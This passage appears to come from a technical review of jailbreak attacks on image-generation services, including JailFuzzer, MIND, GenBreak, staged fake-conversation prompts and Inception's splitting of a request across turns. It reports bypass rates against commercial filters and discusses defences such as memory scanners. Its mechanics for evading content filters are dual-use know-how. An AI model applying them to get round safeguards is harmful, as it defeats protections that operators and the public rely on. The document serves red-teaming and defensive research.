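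The percentages are consistent with a test on 109 prompts. If that was the number, 20 prompts failed without memory and none failed with a moderate amount of memory, which is too large a difference to be luck. Doubling the number of examples available to the second agent had little effect.

Without memory, the program could still see its current prompt and the resulting picture, so it reached 81.65% with this feedback alone. The memory added lessons from other forbidden prompts, whereas PAIR's record holds only earlier attempts at the same request. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that JailFuzzer does worse when an attacker has only one prompt and nothing stored, but a starting pool of 50 prompts was enough for a bypass rate of 98%.

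They attribute the collapse in the last row to the vision-language model, which strays from its task when its input gets too long. The model dates from 2023, and a current one could probably use a much longer list. But length may not be the only problem. The attacker in *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (Ma, Han and colleagues, 2026) keeps the full history of prompts, pictures and judgements, while its models stay fixed. Ma and colleagues argue that simply accumulating this feedback adds noise and repetition, so their program picks out the most harmful results so far and compares the two latest attempts.

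When Dong and colleagues sent the successful prompts again with fresh random noise, only about half passed the same filter, so the 100% bypass rate probably includes some successes that were due to chance. The program bypassed the filter for 33% of prompts after the first round, 62% after the second and 97% after the third. But later rounds add attempts as well as experience, so the test without memory is better evidence that memory helps. Other researchers have measured much lower success rates for JailFuzzer, and a later section examines this conflict.

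### A chat fuzzer against image filters

*LLM-Fuzzer* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) is a counterpart to JailFuzzer built for chat models, and Dong and colleagues used it for one of the few direct tests of transfer. It starts from templates that people have written to jailbreak chat models. Each template sets up a story or a role and leaves a gap for the forbidden question. The program rewords a template, inserts a question and sends the result to the target. If the answer is harmful, it keeps the new template to reuse with other questions. When choosing what to reword next, it favours templates that have worked but sometimes picks others.

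LLM-Fuzzer bypassed a blocklist on Stable Diffusion for 58% of prompts, and JailFuzzer did so for 100%. Against a trained text classifier, the rates were 51% and 88%, respectively.

Dong and colleagues suspected that LLM-Fuzzer depended on its templates, so they also ran it on the chat model GPT-3.5. It succeeded 96% of the time with templates and 52% when it started from the bare requests. The 52% rate is close to the two results on image filters. The match may be partly coincidence, because a harmful answer and a bypassed filter are different kinds of success. Still, it suggests that the method of rewording and retrying transferred to image systems, but the large benefit of the templates did not.

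A template works on a chat model because the model follows instructions. A user might tell the model that it is a vet in a novel who answers every question about dogs. If the model adopts the role, the user gets the advice and can ignore the novel. An image generator would draw the vet alongside the dog, which is the problem with stories that the first section described. A blocklist or a trained classifier doesn't follow instructions either, and it can still detect the dog in the story.

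This explanation is weaker for services that put a language model in front of the generator, because role-play might influence a model that rewrites or checks prompts. Dong and colleagues themselves added a short instruction to their DALL·E 3 prompts asking the service not to rewrite them.

An attacker can reuse a strategy instead. *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026) evolves short written strategies that a language model follows when it writes prompts for new scenes. The strategies stay in the attacker's memory, and the image service receives only the finished prompts. In tests on DALL·E 3, Google's Nano Banana 2 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, people confirmed violations for up to 13% of prompts.

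### What replaces the chat reply

Image services usually explain refusals less fully than chat models do. Zhang and colleagues distinguish only two responses, a picture or no picture, because the user can't tell whether a defence has altered the picture.

In *Dynamic Defense Profiling Enables Cognitive Jailbreak of Text-to-Image Models*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind SneakyPrompt, try to extract more information from the same responses. Their program, MIND, uses a vision-language model, an unsafe-image detector and CLIP to sort each result into one of five types.

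| Result | At the dog service | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Text refusal | A message that declines the request | A text check caught the prompt |
| Blocked image | A black or blurred picture | The prompt passed, but an image filter caught the dog |
| Sanitised image | A porch with an empty rug | The image model steered away from the dog |
| Harmful but off-target image | A dog in a car park | The defences failed, but the scene drifted |
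| Success | A dog asleep on a porch | The prompt passed and kept its content |

MIND gives no reward for a text refusal, a small reward for a blocked image, and larger rewards for results closer to success. It can therefore choose one failed prompt over another. SneakyPrompt gave a blocked request the same penalty whichever filter caught it.

The explanations are guesses, and some services make them unreliable. If a service returns the same black picture whenever it blocks a request, the picture doesn't show whether the text or the image triggered the block. An empty rug is ambiguous too, as the first section noted. Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the guesses on six known defences and found that MIND identified the right one after the first round in 82% to 98% of cases. Each test used a single research defence, and a commercial service with several layers may be harder to identify.

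### Updating a belief about the filter

MIND treats the defence as a hidden state, which is compatible with a stateless target because the hidden state is the service's fixed set of rules, not a record of earlier requests. The attacker doesn't know these rules, but a stateless target makes them easier to infer, since evidence from the first request still applies at the thirtieth unless the operator changes the service.

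The program keeps a running estimate of how strict the service is, whether it relies more on text or image checks, and how easily rewording makes the picture drift. It also keeps a number $G(c)$ for each concept $c$, its estimate of the probability that the concept triggers a block. After a text refusal or a sanitised image, a language model names the concept most likely to be responsible and gives its confidence $p$. The update is

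$$G(c) \leftarrow G(c) + \eta\,(1 - G(c))\,p$$

where $\eta$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the estimate moves.

Suppose MIND starts with $G(\text{dog}) = 0.2$ and the service refuses a request for a dog on a porch. If the language model assigns 90% confidence to "dog" as the cause, and $\eta$ is 0.5 for illustration, the estimate rises to $0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.56$. A second refusal with the same confidence raises it to about 0.76, and MIND advises its prompt writer to avoid the word. The next prompt describes the animal without naming it, and the service returns a black picture. MIND now treats an image filter as more likely and might advise a different artistic style, since more rewording alone would do little about it.

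Yang, Zhang and colleagues call this an approximate Bayesian update. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence, can also lower an estimate. Suppose MIND has wrongly blamed "leash" and put its estimate at 0.56, and then a prompt with a leash passes. If such prompts pass 10% of the time when the service is sensitive to leashes and 90% of the time when it isn't, Bayes' rule gives

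$$\frac{0.56 \times 0.1}{0.56 \times 0.1 + 0.44 \times 0.9} \approx 0.12$$

The published formula can only raise a concept's estimate, so MIND may go on avoiding leashes for no reason.

This flaw may not matter much in practice. When Yang, Zhang and colleagues added 20% noise to the language model's explanations, MIND's success rate against a trained text classifier fell only from 88.42% to 84.21%. They take this as evidence that the method tolerates errors. It could also mean that the concept estimates contribute little to the method's success.

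### How MIND fared against different defences

The main test used 95 prompts for sexual content. Yang, Zhang and colleagues ran MIND with either Vicuna or Llama as the language model that writes the prompts, and compared it with six earlier attacks, including JailFuzzer. The last column shows the most successful of those six in each row. The first eight rows cover defences for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the last four cover separate image systems.

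| Defence or system | MIND, Vicuna | MIND, Llama | Best earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | 93.7% | 100% | 96.8% |
| Trained text classifier | 80.0% | 88.4% | 42.1% |
| Stable Diffusion's own output filter | 89.5% | 86.3% | 49.5% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 55.8% | 51.6% | 35.8% |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 36.8% | 36.8% | 20.0% |
| SafeGen, another altered model | 34.7% | 26.3% | 14.7% |
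| Output filter and Safe Latent Diffusion | 57.9% | 46.3% | 35.8% |
| Both of these and the text classifier | 24.2% | 18.9% | 7.4% |
| SDXL | 97.9% | 97.9% | 63.2% |
| Wan 2.5, from Alibaba | 77.9% | 91.6% | 30.5% |
| Seedream 5.0, from ByteDance | 73.7% | 86.3% | 32.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.1% | 70.5% | 22.1% |

MIND's highest success rate on Gemini 3 Pro was 70.52%, and it never exceeded 24.21% against the three combined defences. If the three defences had stopped attacks independently, the Vicuna version would have succeeded about 40% of the time ($0.80 \times 0.895 \times 0.558 \approx 0.40$), so the combination worked better than its parts would suggest.

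Most of the extra protection came from the text classifier. Adding the output filter to Safe Latent Diffusion did not lower the Vicuna version's success rate, but adding the classifier as well cut it from 57.9% to 24.2%. This fits the conflict, described in the section on rewording, between hiding a meaning from a text classifier and conveying it to an altered image model.

MMA-Diffusion was the best earlier attack in every row except the one with three defences. It uses gradients and does most of its search before contacting the target, while JailFuzzer learns from the target's responses. Feedback and memory evidently don't guarantee a better attack than a strong offline search.

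The success rates depend heavily on how success is judged. A picture counted as a success if NudeNet flagged it, even if it didn't match the original prompt. When Yang, Zhang and colleagues also required a minimum CLIP similarity, the best result on Gemini 3 Pro fell from 70.52% to 57.89%. Raising NudeNet's threshold lowered one of the 97.9% results on SDXL to 78.9%. Two people checked 100 samples and largely agreed with the automatic verdicts.

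Kharlapenko and colleagues found NudeNet much less reliable on recent commercial systems. On Nano Banana Pro, Google's Gemini 3 Pro image model, human annotators judged 60% of the pictures NudeNet flagged to be explicit violations. If the same share applied to MIND's pictures, its 70.52% would fall to about 42%. The annotators may have used a stricter standard, though, and NudeNet also missed 88% of the violations they found.

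An attack guided by a detector's score can also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Kharlapenko and colleagues trained another feedback-based attack, RPG-RT, on DALL·E 3 with NudeNet as the judge. NudeNet classified 17 of 33 prompts as successes, but a judge they had calibrated against human labels found violations in only 3 pictures from 990 requests.

### Separating memory from feedback

Yang, Zhang and colleagues weakened one part of MIND at a time, with SDXL as the target.

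| Version | What the attacker still had | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full program | Everything | 97.89% | 14.33 |
| No stored strategies from past successes | Five result types and the profile of the defence | 91.58% | 15.40 |
| Simple pass-or-fail signals | The profile and past strategies | 84.21% | 23.40 |
| No profile of the defence | Five result types and past strategies | 83.16% | 24.96 |

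On this target, detailed feedback on how an attempt failed helped more than stored strategies that had worked on other prompts. The feedback added nearly fourteen percentage points and saved nine queries per prompt, while the stored strategies added about six points and saved roughly one query.

The table doesn't fully separate the effects of memory and feedback. The profile is a form of attacker memory because it summarizes earlier results, and MIND kept it when the stored strategies were removed. The profile also depends on feedback, so with only pass-or-fail signals, MIND had both a poorer profile and less information about the latest attempt. The fourteen-point difference reflects both losses.

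JailFuzzer gained more from memory, about 18 points and five queries, but it had cruder feedback and a different target. Stored examples may make up for some of the information that a plain block lacks. SDXL was also the easiest of the four separate systems for MIND, which left little room for memory to improve the results, so memory might help more on a harder target.

A cleaner experiment would test the same attacker under four conditions: with both memory and feedback, with memory only, with feedback only, and with neither. The last condition would be the fresh-prompt comparison suggested earlier for PAIR, which the memory tests in JailFuzzer and MIND both omit.

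The pass-or-fail result gives operators a rough idea of what vague refusals could achieve. An attacker who can't tell whether a text filter or an image filter blocked a request would probably need more requests and fail somewhat more often. But MIND still succeeded with 84% of prompts on SDXL, so withholding reasons would mainly slow such an attacker down. It would also make refusals harder for ordinary users to understand.

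### Training the attacker in advance

JailFuzzer and MIND learn while they attack. An attacker can also do the learning beforehand and store the results in a language model's weights.

*GenBreak* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) trained a small language model on examples of rewritten prompts, then trained it further against open versions of Stable Diffusion with text and image filters. The model earned rewards for harmful pictures, more if the prompt and picture also passed the filters, and further rewards for varied prompts without openly sensitive words. Pictures flagged by the filter were still available during training. A closed service would withhold them, so the open models gave the attacker better feedback than the real target could.

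Wang and colleagues then sent 100 prompts for nudity to each of three commercial services, with one attempt per prompt. On Leonardo.Ai, 70% of the prompts passed and produced a picture above their harm threshold, compared with 47% on Stability AI's service and 30% on fal.ai. They scored harm by averaging the results of up to three automatic detectors. On the same services, an earlier attack called ART had a high bypass rate, with 89% to 97% of its prompts passing the filters, but a low attack success rate, with at most 6% producing harmful pictures.

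If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, three independent prompts would produce at least one harmful picture about 66% of the time. An attacker who trains beforehand may therefore need only a few requests and no feedback from the service between them.

Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Safeguarded Text-to-Image Models via Large Language Models*, describe a similar method, PromptTune, which builds on AdvPrompter, an attack that trains one language model to jailbreak another. A language model writes two versions of each forbidden prompt, and a protected image model generates an image from each. If at least one image passes the defence and resembles the original request closely enough, the better version is marked as preferred, and training makes the language model more likely to write prompts like it.

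The language model got 23% to 29% of prompts past a trained text classifier before its own training and 70% to 83% afterwards, depending on the set of prompts. These figures measure only whether the classifier let the prompt pass. On MACE, a model altered to forget forbidden concepts, training barely changed how closely the pictures resembled the original requests.

Jiang and colleagues call the method query-free because a new forbidden prompt needs no trial requests, but training did need them. Each of the 66,000 training examples involved two rewritten prompts, for a total of at least 132,000 requests. At the 2.5 cents per image quoted in the first section, those would cost about $3,300 on a commercial service, and the operator would have many chances to notice. Jiang and colleagues used an open model, so the requests took only computing time.

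Advance training can also improve live refinement. When SneakyPrompt started from PromptTune's prompts, its bypass rate against the text classifier rose from 46% to 96% on one set of prompts, and the average number of queries fell from 5.6 to 3.6.

An attack trained in advance may fail if the real target is stricter than the practice model. Wang and colleagues attribute GenBreak's good transfer partly to practice conditions that resembled commercial services. Kharlapenko and colleagues tested mismatched conditions, using two other trained attacks and one image model whose moderation they could tighten. The attacks succeeded with 13.0% and 8.3% of pictures under the loose setting they had trained on, and with none under the strict one. Training under the strict setting also failed, because successes were too rare for the attackers to learn from.

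## A staged conversation inside one prompt, tested on DALL·E 3

Crescendo relies on the target's memory of earlier turns, which a stateless image generator lacks. An attacker can instead write a prompt containing an invented conversation in which the service has already agreed to a series of requests, and end it by asking for one more step. Aqrawi and Abbasi (2024) named this the Single-Turn Crescendo Attack in *Well, that escalated quickly* and tried it on chat models.

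Their prompts described three exchanges, each a little closer to the forbidden subject. Like Crescendo, the attack exploits the model's tendency to continue a pattern, but here the attacker writes both sides of the conversation. Most of the models they tried, including GPT-4o, complied with both requests, one for swearing and one for a false rumour about a famous singer's ancestry. Claude and some of the Llama models resisted better. Two tasks are enough to show that the attack can work, but too few to estimate how often it does.

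This fits the earlier finding by Bullwinkel and colleagues that a Crescendo conversation pasted into one user prompt affects a chat model in almost the same way as a real conversation. They infer that the models give no special status to their own earlier messages.

The replies may not be necessary. *One-Shot is Enough* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2025) took 537 conversations in which people had jailbroken chat models and merged only the user's messages from each into a single prompt. The merged prompts succeeded 70.6% to 95.9% of the time, depending on the model, and beat the original conversations by up to 17.5 percentage points. The comparison favours the merged prompts, because the paper tried three layouts and used the most harmful answer as the combined score. If each layout succeeded independently 60% of the time, at least one of the three would succeed 94% of the time. But if merged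 prompts do about as well as real conversations, the pretence that the model has already complied may matter less than the gradual series of requests.

### Describing pictures that never existed

Kwartler, Bagan and colleagues, including Aqrawi and Abbasi, adapted the method to images in *An indicator for effectiveness of text-to-image guardrails utilizing the Single-Turn Crescendo Attack* (2024). The chat version puts invented text replies in the prompt. Because an image service replies with pictures, the adapted prompt describes what the service supposedly drew. Each of the three staged exchanges pairs a request with such a description and adds an element to the scene. The prompt ends with a small, harmless request about the finished picture.

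At the dog-banning service, a user might write a prompt that describes an earlier picture of a porch, then the same porch with a basket, then a dog asleep in the basket, and finally requests softer light. None of these pictures exists, so the generator can't just adjust the light and has to draw the whole scene from the description, including the dog.

Unlike a role-play template, the invented history describes the wanted picture, so little of the prompt is wasted. However, it may still name the forbidden thing. A blocklist would find "dog" there as easily as anywhere else, so the history can help only against a filter that considers context.

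### The test and its results

Kwartler and colleagues used a language model to generate 101 forbidden scenarios and added variations, for example by changing the setting. The themes included violence, public figures, drug abuse, racism and personal information. A language model with its refusals removed then turned each short prompt into a staged one.

They sent both kinds of prompt to DALL·E 3 through OpenAI's API, and to Flux Schnell, a model from Black Forest Labs. Flux Schnell refused none of the prompts, so it served as the control. GPT-4o judged whether each picture was safe, and people reviewed the pictures it marked as unsafe. Each result could be a refusal, a harmless picture or an unsafe one.

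| Prompts | DALL·E 3, unsafe | Flux Schnell, unsafe | DALL·E 3 as a share of the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.3% | 18.1% | 7% |
| Staged | 18.5% | 42.7% | 43% |
| Rise | 14.2-fold | 2.4-fold | 6.0-fold |

DALL·E 3 still refused 58.4% of the staged prompts. It generated images for the other 41.6%, and about 44% of those images were unsafe (18.5/41.6), almost the same as the 42.7% for the control model, which refused nothing. DALL·E 3's remaining protection therefore seems to have come almost entirely from refusals, although the prompts that got through may have been milder than average.

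With the staged prompts, DALL·E 3 produced unsafe pictures at a rate of 18.5%, and the uncensored control produced them more than twice as often. Kwartler and colleagues emphasise that the attack brought DALL·E 3 to the level of an uncensored model, but its rate matches only the control's rate with direct prompts, which was 18.1%.

### Correcting for more violent scenes

The control never refused, so fewer refusals can't explain its rise from 18.1% to 42.7%. Something else in the staged prompts must have caused it, most likely their more detailed descriptions of harmful scenes. A short prompt for a fight may produce an image of two people glaring at each other, while a staged prompt is more likely to mention the weapon and the blood.

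Dividing DALL·E 3's rate by the control's corrects for this, at least roughly:

$$R_{\text{direct}} = \frac{1.3}{18.1} \approx 0.07 \qquad R_{\text{staged}} = \frac{18.5}{42.7} \approx 0.43$$

The corrected rise is sixfold, compared with fourteenfold in the raw figures. If staging had changed only how often a prompt leads to an unsafe picture when nothing blocks it, DALL·E 3 would have stayed at 7% of the control's rate, and the staged prompts would have produced unsafe pictures about 3% of the time instead of 18.5%. Most of the increase therefore remains after the correction.

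The ratio also cancels some of the judge's errors. The human reviewers saw only the pictures GPT-4o had marked unsafe, so they could correct its false alarms but not find the unsafe pictures it missed. If GPT-4o missed a fifth of the unsafe pictures from each system, both rates would be a fifth too low, but the ratio would still be correct.

Flux Schnell is a different image model, though. The ideal control would have been DALL·E 3 with its filters off, which only OpenAI could have run. If DALL·E 3 were, say, 20% more likely than Flux Schnell to draw violence when asked, that difference would cancel out of the sixfold figure provided it was the same for short and long prompts, but it may not have been. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes closer adherence to the caption as one of the model's main improvements over DALL·E 2, and this could matter more when the prompt is long.

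The small rate for direct prompts is a bigger weakness, because the whole comparison depends on it. Kwartler and colleagues don't state how many prompts they had after adding the variations, but it must have been more than 101, since no whole number of pictures out of 101 gives 1.3%. If there were 300, 1.3% would be four pictures, and the usual 95% interval would run from about 0.4% to 3.4%. That uncertainty alone would allow a corrected rise from about twofold to twentyfold. Variations on the same scenario are also likely to succeed or fail together, which makes the true uncertainty larger. Some increase is very likely, but "sixfold" is a rough estimate.

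The judge also applied a broad standard. It checked for elements such as weapons, blood, drugs or a person of public interest, and the published criteria don't require the picture to match the original scenario. A staged prompt introduces a new element at each step, so it has more chances to include something on the list.

### Did the false history do the work?

The staged prompts differed from the direct ones in at least four ways. They were longer and more detailed, built up the scene in stages, claimed that the service had already drawn it, and ended with a harmless request. The rewriting could also soften the wording, as in one published example where a named celebrity became a man who resembled him. Kwartler and colleagues changed all of this at once and didn't test an equally detailed prompt without the invented conversation, so their results can't show which change mattered.

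Detail alone can get many prompts past DALL·E 3. DACA uses no false history, yet in the tests by Zhang and colleagues 65% of its prompts passed and 50% produced sensitive pictures, compared with 41.6% and 18.5% for the staged prompts. The prompts and judges were different, so this doesn't establish that DACA is the better attack. But the staged prompts also split a scene into elements and surround the worst ones with harmless detail, which may also explain their success. Prompt dilution might add to the effect.

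DALL·E 3's own rewriting makes the cause harder to find. A language model revised every prompt before the image model received it. According to OpenAI, this step was supposed to remove the names of public figures and describe branded objects generically, and it could change a prompt's meaning. Developers couldn't turn it off, according to OpenAI documentation quoted in the forum post *Dalle-3 is unusable via API*. Microsoft's Azure guide to this feature, *Prompt transformation*, adds that the same prompt could produce different revisions.

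The rewriter was a language model, so the attack could have worked on it as the inventors intended. The rewriter might have accepted the invented conversation as real and written a description of the dog in the basket that it would otherwise have toned down. It could also have discarded the conversation and kept only the scenery, in which case the image model drew from an ordinary detailed prompt and the false history didn't influence the drawing itself. The service returned the revised wording with each picture, and Kwartler and colleagues could have used it to compare these explanations, but their analysis doesn't use it.

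The rewriter also made the two systems less comparable. It added detail to short prompts, so DALL·E 3 generated images from expanded descriptions even for the direct scenarios. Nothing in the published procedure indicates that the control also received expanded descriptions.

Added detail and softer wording probably explain much of the rise. They are enough to explain the control's increase, and DACA shows that they can work on DALL·E 3. The invented history may also have contributed, but its effect has not been measured.

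### An experiment that would separate the causes

A better test would use four versions of each scenario, adding one feature at a time. The last three would have the same scene elements, similar length and equally direct wording. All four would end with the same harmless request.

| Version | Full detail | Built up in stages | Claims earlier pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short direct prompt | No | No | No |
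| Plain description of the finished scene | Yes | No | No |
| Series of instructions for one new picture | Yes | Yes | No |
| Invented conversation | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The important comparison is between the series of instructions and the invented conversation, because they differ only in the claim that an earlier exchange took place. If they produce unsafe pictures equally often, the false history doesn't make the attack more effective. If the plain description produces them just as often, the stages don't help either, and the attack is just rewording.

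The tester should send all four versions to the target and the control in random order, several times each, and save any revised prompts. The judge should see only the picture and the original scenario. Repeating the test on a service with no language model in front of the generator would also help. Such a service is much less able to process the prompt as a conversation, so any remaining advantage would probably come from the wording rather than from misplaced trust in the invented exchange.

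This would not cost much. Suppose the series of instructions produces unsafe pictures 12% of the time and the invented conversation 18.5%. Using the standard formula for comparing two proportions, about 480 independent prompts per version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Four versions would need 1,920 pictures from the target, or about $48 at the 2.5 cents per image quoted in the first section.

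Kwartler and colleagues suggest a defence that checks whether the described conversation took place. This is easy for a strictly stateless service, since a request that arrives without history can't be continuing a conversation. Refusing every prompt that claims to continue one would be too harsh, because some users wrongly assume that the service remembers their last picture. A safer rule would be to treat the supposed earlier pictures as part of the current request and judge the complete scene, so the dog in the basket would count as a request for a dog.

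### A target that is no longer available

Nobody can run this experiment on the original service any more. Microsoft retired DALL·E 3 on Azure on 4 March 2026, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives 12 May 2026 as the date it left OpenAI's API. OpenAI has also withdrawn the DALL·E tool from ChatGPT. The successors don't last long either. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that GPT-Image-2.6 was released on 4 November 2026, and six days later OpenAI announced that GPT-Image-2, one of the recommended replacements for DALL·E 3, would close in February 2027. Testers who want comparable results over several years need to keep their prompts and judging rules, because the model they tested may be withdrawn.

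No one appears to have published a repeat of the staged-prompt test on newer image systems. In the closest later work, *Trojan Horse Prompting*, Duan and Qian (2025) gave an invented conversation history to a Gemini image model that accepts earlier turns, but they show only sample pictures and report no success rates.

Choi and Seo (2026) tested OpenAI's newer GPT series with a different method, using 240 prompts for politically sensitive pictures of 36 public figures. The models blocked every original prompt, but the attack succeeded up to 86% of the time. A defence with several layers reduced this to 11%. So a newer model that refuses every direct prompt could still be vulnerable to staged ones.

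## Inception, an attack on image services that do remember

Inception, the attack that Zhao and colleagues published in 2025, uses a real conversation, whereas the staged prompts in the previous section described one that had never taken place. It sends a forbidden request in harmless-looking pieces over several turns, and the service combines them. A stateless service would draw each piece as a separate picture, so the attack appears to need memory, although the experiments show this less clearly than the design suggests.

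### Three kinds of session memory

Commercial services don't reveal how they store conversations, so Zhao and colleagues built a simulated service, VisionFlow, around Stable Diffusion 3.5. Its memory can work in three ways, all taken from tools developers use to build chat products.

Suppose a user of the dog-banning service asks for a porch in the afternoon, then for an animal asleep on the top step, then for long soft ears, and finally for a leather collar. A service that keeps the full history joins the four requests into one prompt. It loses nothing, but the prompt grows with every turn. A service that keeps a running summary has a language model condense the conversation after each turn, perhaps to "a long-eared animal asleep on a sunny porch", which leaves out the collar. The third kind of service stores each request as an embedding and retrieves the earlier ones closest in meaning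 to the latest. When the user mentions the collar, it might retrieve the animal and the ears but not the porch.

Zhao and colleagues tested how well each kind of memory preserves a request by switching off the filters, splitting 30 prompts into pieces and comparing the reassembled text with the original. They treat a similarity score of 0.8 as the same meaning. The full history scored 0.88, retrieval 0.80 and the summary 0.76. Retrieval fell to 0.65 on another set of prompts, possibly because it considered only five requests.

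### What the text filter misses

VisionFlow's text filter checks only the latest message, while the generator receives the combined messages. In the example, the filter checks "long soft ears" and "a leather collar" separately, and neither is a request for a dog. Zhao and colleagues think real filters often work this way because some services combine the messages as embeddings, which leaves no combined text to check. The output filter, however, inspects a picture drawn from the whole conversation.

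Inception first splits the forbidden prompt by its grammar, separating the main clause from the phrases that modify it, so that each piece stays meaningful. If the filter blocks a piece, a language model expands it into a longer description, and the program splits that in turn. "Dog" might become "a tame animal with soft ears and a wagging tail", which yields three new pieces. The program rejects descriptions that stray too far from the original meaning and continues until every piece passes or the query budget runs out.

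VisionFlow discards blocked messages, so its memory holds only the pieces that passed. The attacker doesn't have to remove the blocked ones, whereas Crescendomation had to delete refused questions from the target's history.

### A simple model and its assumptions

Zhao and colleagues justify the splitting with a short calculation. Let $M$ be the total severity of a request and $w$ the threshold above which the filter blocks a message. If the attacker divides the request evenly into $N$ parts, each has severity $M/N$, and all of them pass when

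$$\frac{M}{N} < w, \quad\text{or}\quad N > \frac{M}{w}$$

If a request for a dog has a severity of 0.9 and the threshold is 0.2, $M/w$ is 4.5, so five parts are enough, each with a severity of 0.18. A stricter filter only forces the attacker to use more parts.

The calculation assumes that severity divides evenly, but it rarely does. Cutting "a dog asleep on a porch" into three leaves nearly all of the 0.9 in the word "dog". Zhao and colleagues accept this but argue that the division can, in principle, go on indefinitely. This is why Inception expands blocked pieces. When the program dropped them instead, its success rate on 30 prompts fell from 28.7% to 19.0%. However, expansion uses up queries, and some attacks ended with a piece that still couldn't pass.

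Severity also doesn't add up as the formula requires. Ears, a tail and a collar would each score close to zero, and so would their sum, but together they make a dog. In such cases, splitting is easier than the formula implies. But the parts stored in memory may not combine into the original meaning, and the service may draw a rabbit instead of a dog. Zhao and colleagues found that very fine splitting could soften a scene until the forbidden content disappeared. An attacker therefore can't keep increasing $N$, because the parts become safer to send but less likely to produce the intended picture.

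The third assumption is that nothing checks the combination. A filter that measured the whole request would find a severity of 0.9 whether it arrived in one part or fifty, and the attack would fail, but the filter would have to recognise the dog from its parts. The calculation ignores VisionFlow's output filter, which already made such a check and stopped some attacks but far from all.

### Results in simulation and on commercial services

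The main test used the 100 prompts that Deng and Chen wrote for DACA. OpenAI's moderation models checked both text and pictures, and GPT-4o judged the results. The table compares Inception with two other methods: SneakyPrompt, a token search method; and Chain-of-Attack, a method for chat models that Zhao and colleagues adapted to images.

| Target | Inception | SneakyPrompt | Chain-of-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
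| Simulated service | 32.3% | 12.3% | 4.7% |
| DALL·E 3 through ChatGPT | 48.0% | 18.7% | 9.3% |
| Imagen through Gemini | 52.3% | 21.7% | 12.0% |
| Aurora through Grok | 56.7% | 27.3% | 17.7% |

DACA succeeded with 9.7% of its own prompts on the simulated service. Inception also needed fewer queries than the other two attacks in the table, about 12 per prompt compared with 34 for SneakyPrompt and 18 for Chain-of-Attack. When Zhao and colleagues resent the successful conversations with different random seeds, Inception's success rate fell from 32.3% to 26.3%, so luck accounts for only a small part of the original rate. On a larger set of 1,000 prompts from I2P, Inception succeeded with 26.8% and Chain-of-Attack with 2.4%.

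The judge seems reliable enough for these comparisons. It recognised 93.7% of the pictures that all three human raters had labelled unsafe and raised no false alarms. But Zhao and colleagues removed every picture on which the raters disagreed, so the check left out the hard cases.

The rates of 48.0% to 56.7% on commercial services are surprisingly high, because Zhao and colleagues developed the conversations on the simulated service before sending them to the real ones, and attacks usually weaken when they transfer. The real filters may have been weaker, or the chat models may have been better at assembling the pieces. The rates could also be higher if Zhao and colleagues favoured prompts that had already worked in the simulation.

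### Why the chat method produced the wrong pictures

Chain-of-Attack should have suited a target with memory. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Attack*, designed it to lead a chat model from a harmless topic to a forbidden one. After each message, the program compares three replies with the forbidden request: the current reply $S(t)$, the previous reply $S(t-1)$, and the reply $S'(t)$ that the model gives to the same message without any history. Here $S$ stands for the similarity in meaning. The program moves to the next turn only if

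$$S(t) > S(t-1) \quad\text{and}\quad S(t) > S'(t)$$

The second condition tests whether the target's memory is helping the attack. Against a stateless target, replies with and without history would differ only by chance, so the program could advance only by chance. Escalation attacks generally need session memory, but this one checks for its effect at every step.

In its original setting, Chain-of-Attack succeeded on 68% of 50 requests to GPT-3.5, compared with 60% for PAIR. On the simulated image service, its success rate was 4.7%, although the service kept every turn in memory.

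Zhao and colleagues blame semantic drift. An image service draws the surrounding story, as it does with role-play templates, and session memory makes this worse because each turn adds to the scene. If a chat attack set its questions in a course for veterinary students, the combined prompt might by the fourth turn describe a lecture hall, students, a blackboard and a skeleton on a stand, with the dog as a minor detail or missing.

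The similarity scores support this explanation. On DALL·E 3, pictures from Chain-of-Attack had an average CLIP similarity of 0.179 to the original request, compared with 0.332 for Inception. Deng and Chen's figure for matching pairs was 0.274, so many of the Chain-of-Attack pictures probably showed something else entirely.

The adaptation may have weakened the attack as well. Zhao and colleagues describe the image version as using lists of prompts written by GPT-3.5, while the original adjusts each message to the target's last reply. When Yang, Tang and colleagues removed that feedback, success on GPT-3.5 fell from 68% to 28%. A version that examined each picture and corrected the drift might therefore do better than this adaptation's 4.7%.

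### Checking the combined history

Zhao and colleagues tested many filters against Inception. The figures below come from their set of 30 prompts.

| Checks in place | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text filter only, average of three | 45.3% |
| Image filter only, average of six | 34.6% |
| Text and image filters, average of seven pairs | 33.6% |
| OpenAI's text and image moderation | 28.7% |
| The same, with a caption check added | 24.7% |
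| The same, with a scan of the combined memory added | 21.3% |
| LlavaGuard, the strictest single image filter | 22.7% |

Image filters stopped more attacks than text filters because the generated image recombines the pieces of the prompt. Adding a text filter to an image filter lowered the average attack success rate by only one percentage point.

The memory scanner is the most direct defense against Inception. Before anything reaches the generator, the scanner applies OpenAI's moderation model to what the memory has assembled, whether that is the full history, a summary or a set of retrieved turns. It lowered the attack's success rate by 7.4 percentage points on the 30 prompts and by 4.6 points, from 32.3% to 27.7%, on the larger set. The first drop is about two prompts out of 30, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

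The scanner has less effect than one might expect, given that it removes the weakness Inception is meant to exploit. Zhao and colleagues explain that splitting is hard to reverse. The assembled text lists soft ears, a wagging tail and a collar, and a moderation model looking for forbidden subjects finds none. Deng and Chen had the same difficulty when they summarised DACA's prompts. The attacker can also respond by trying other pieces, and the average number of queries did rise by one to two.

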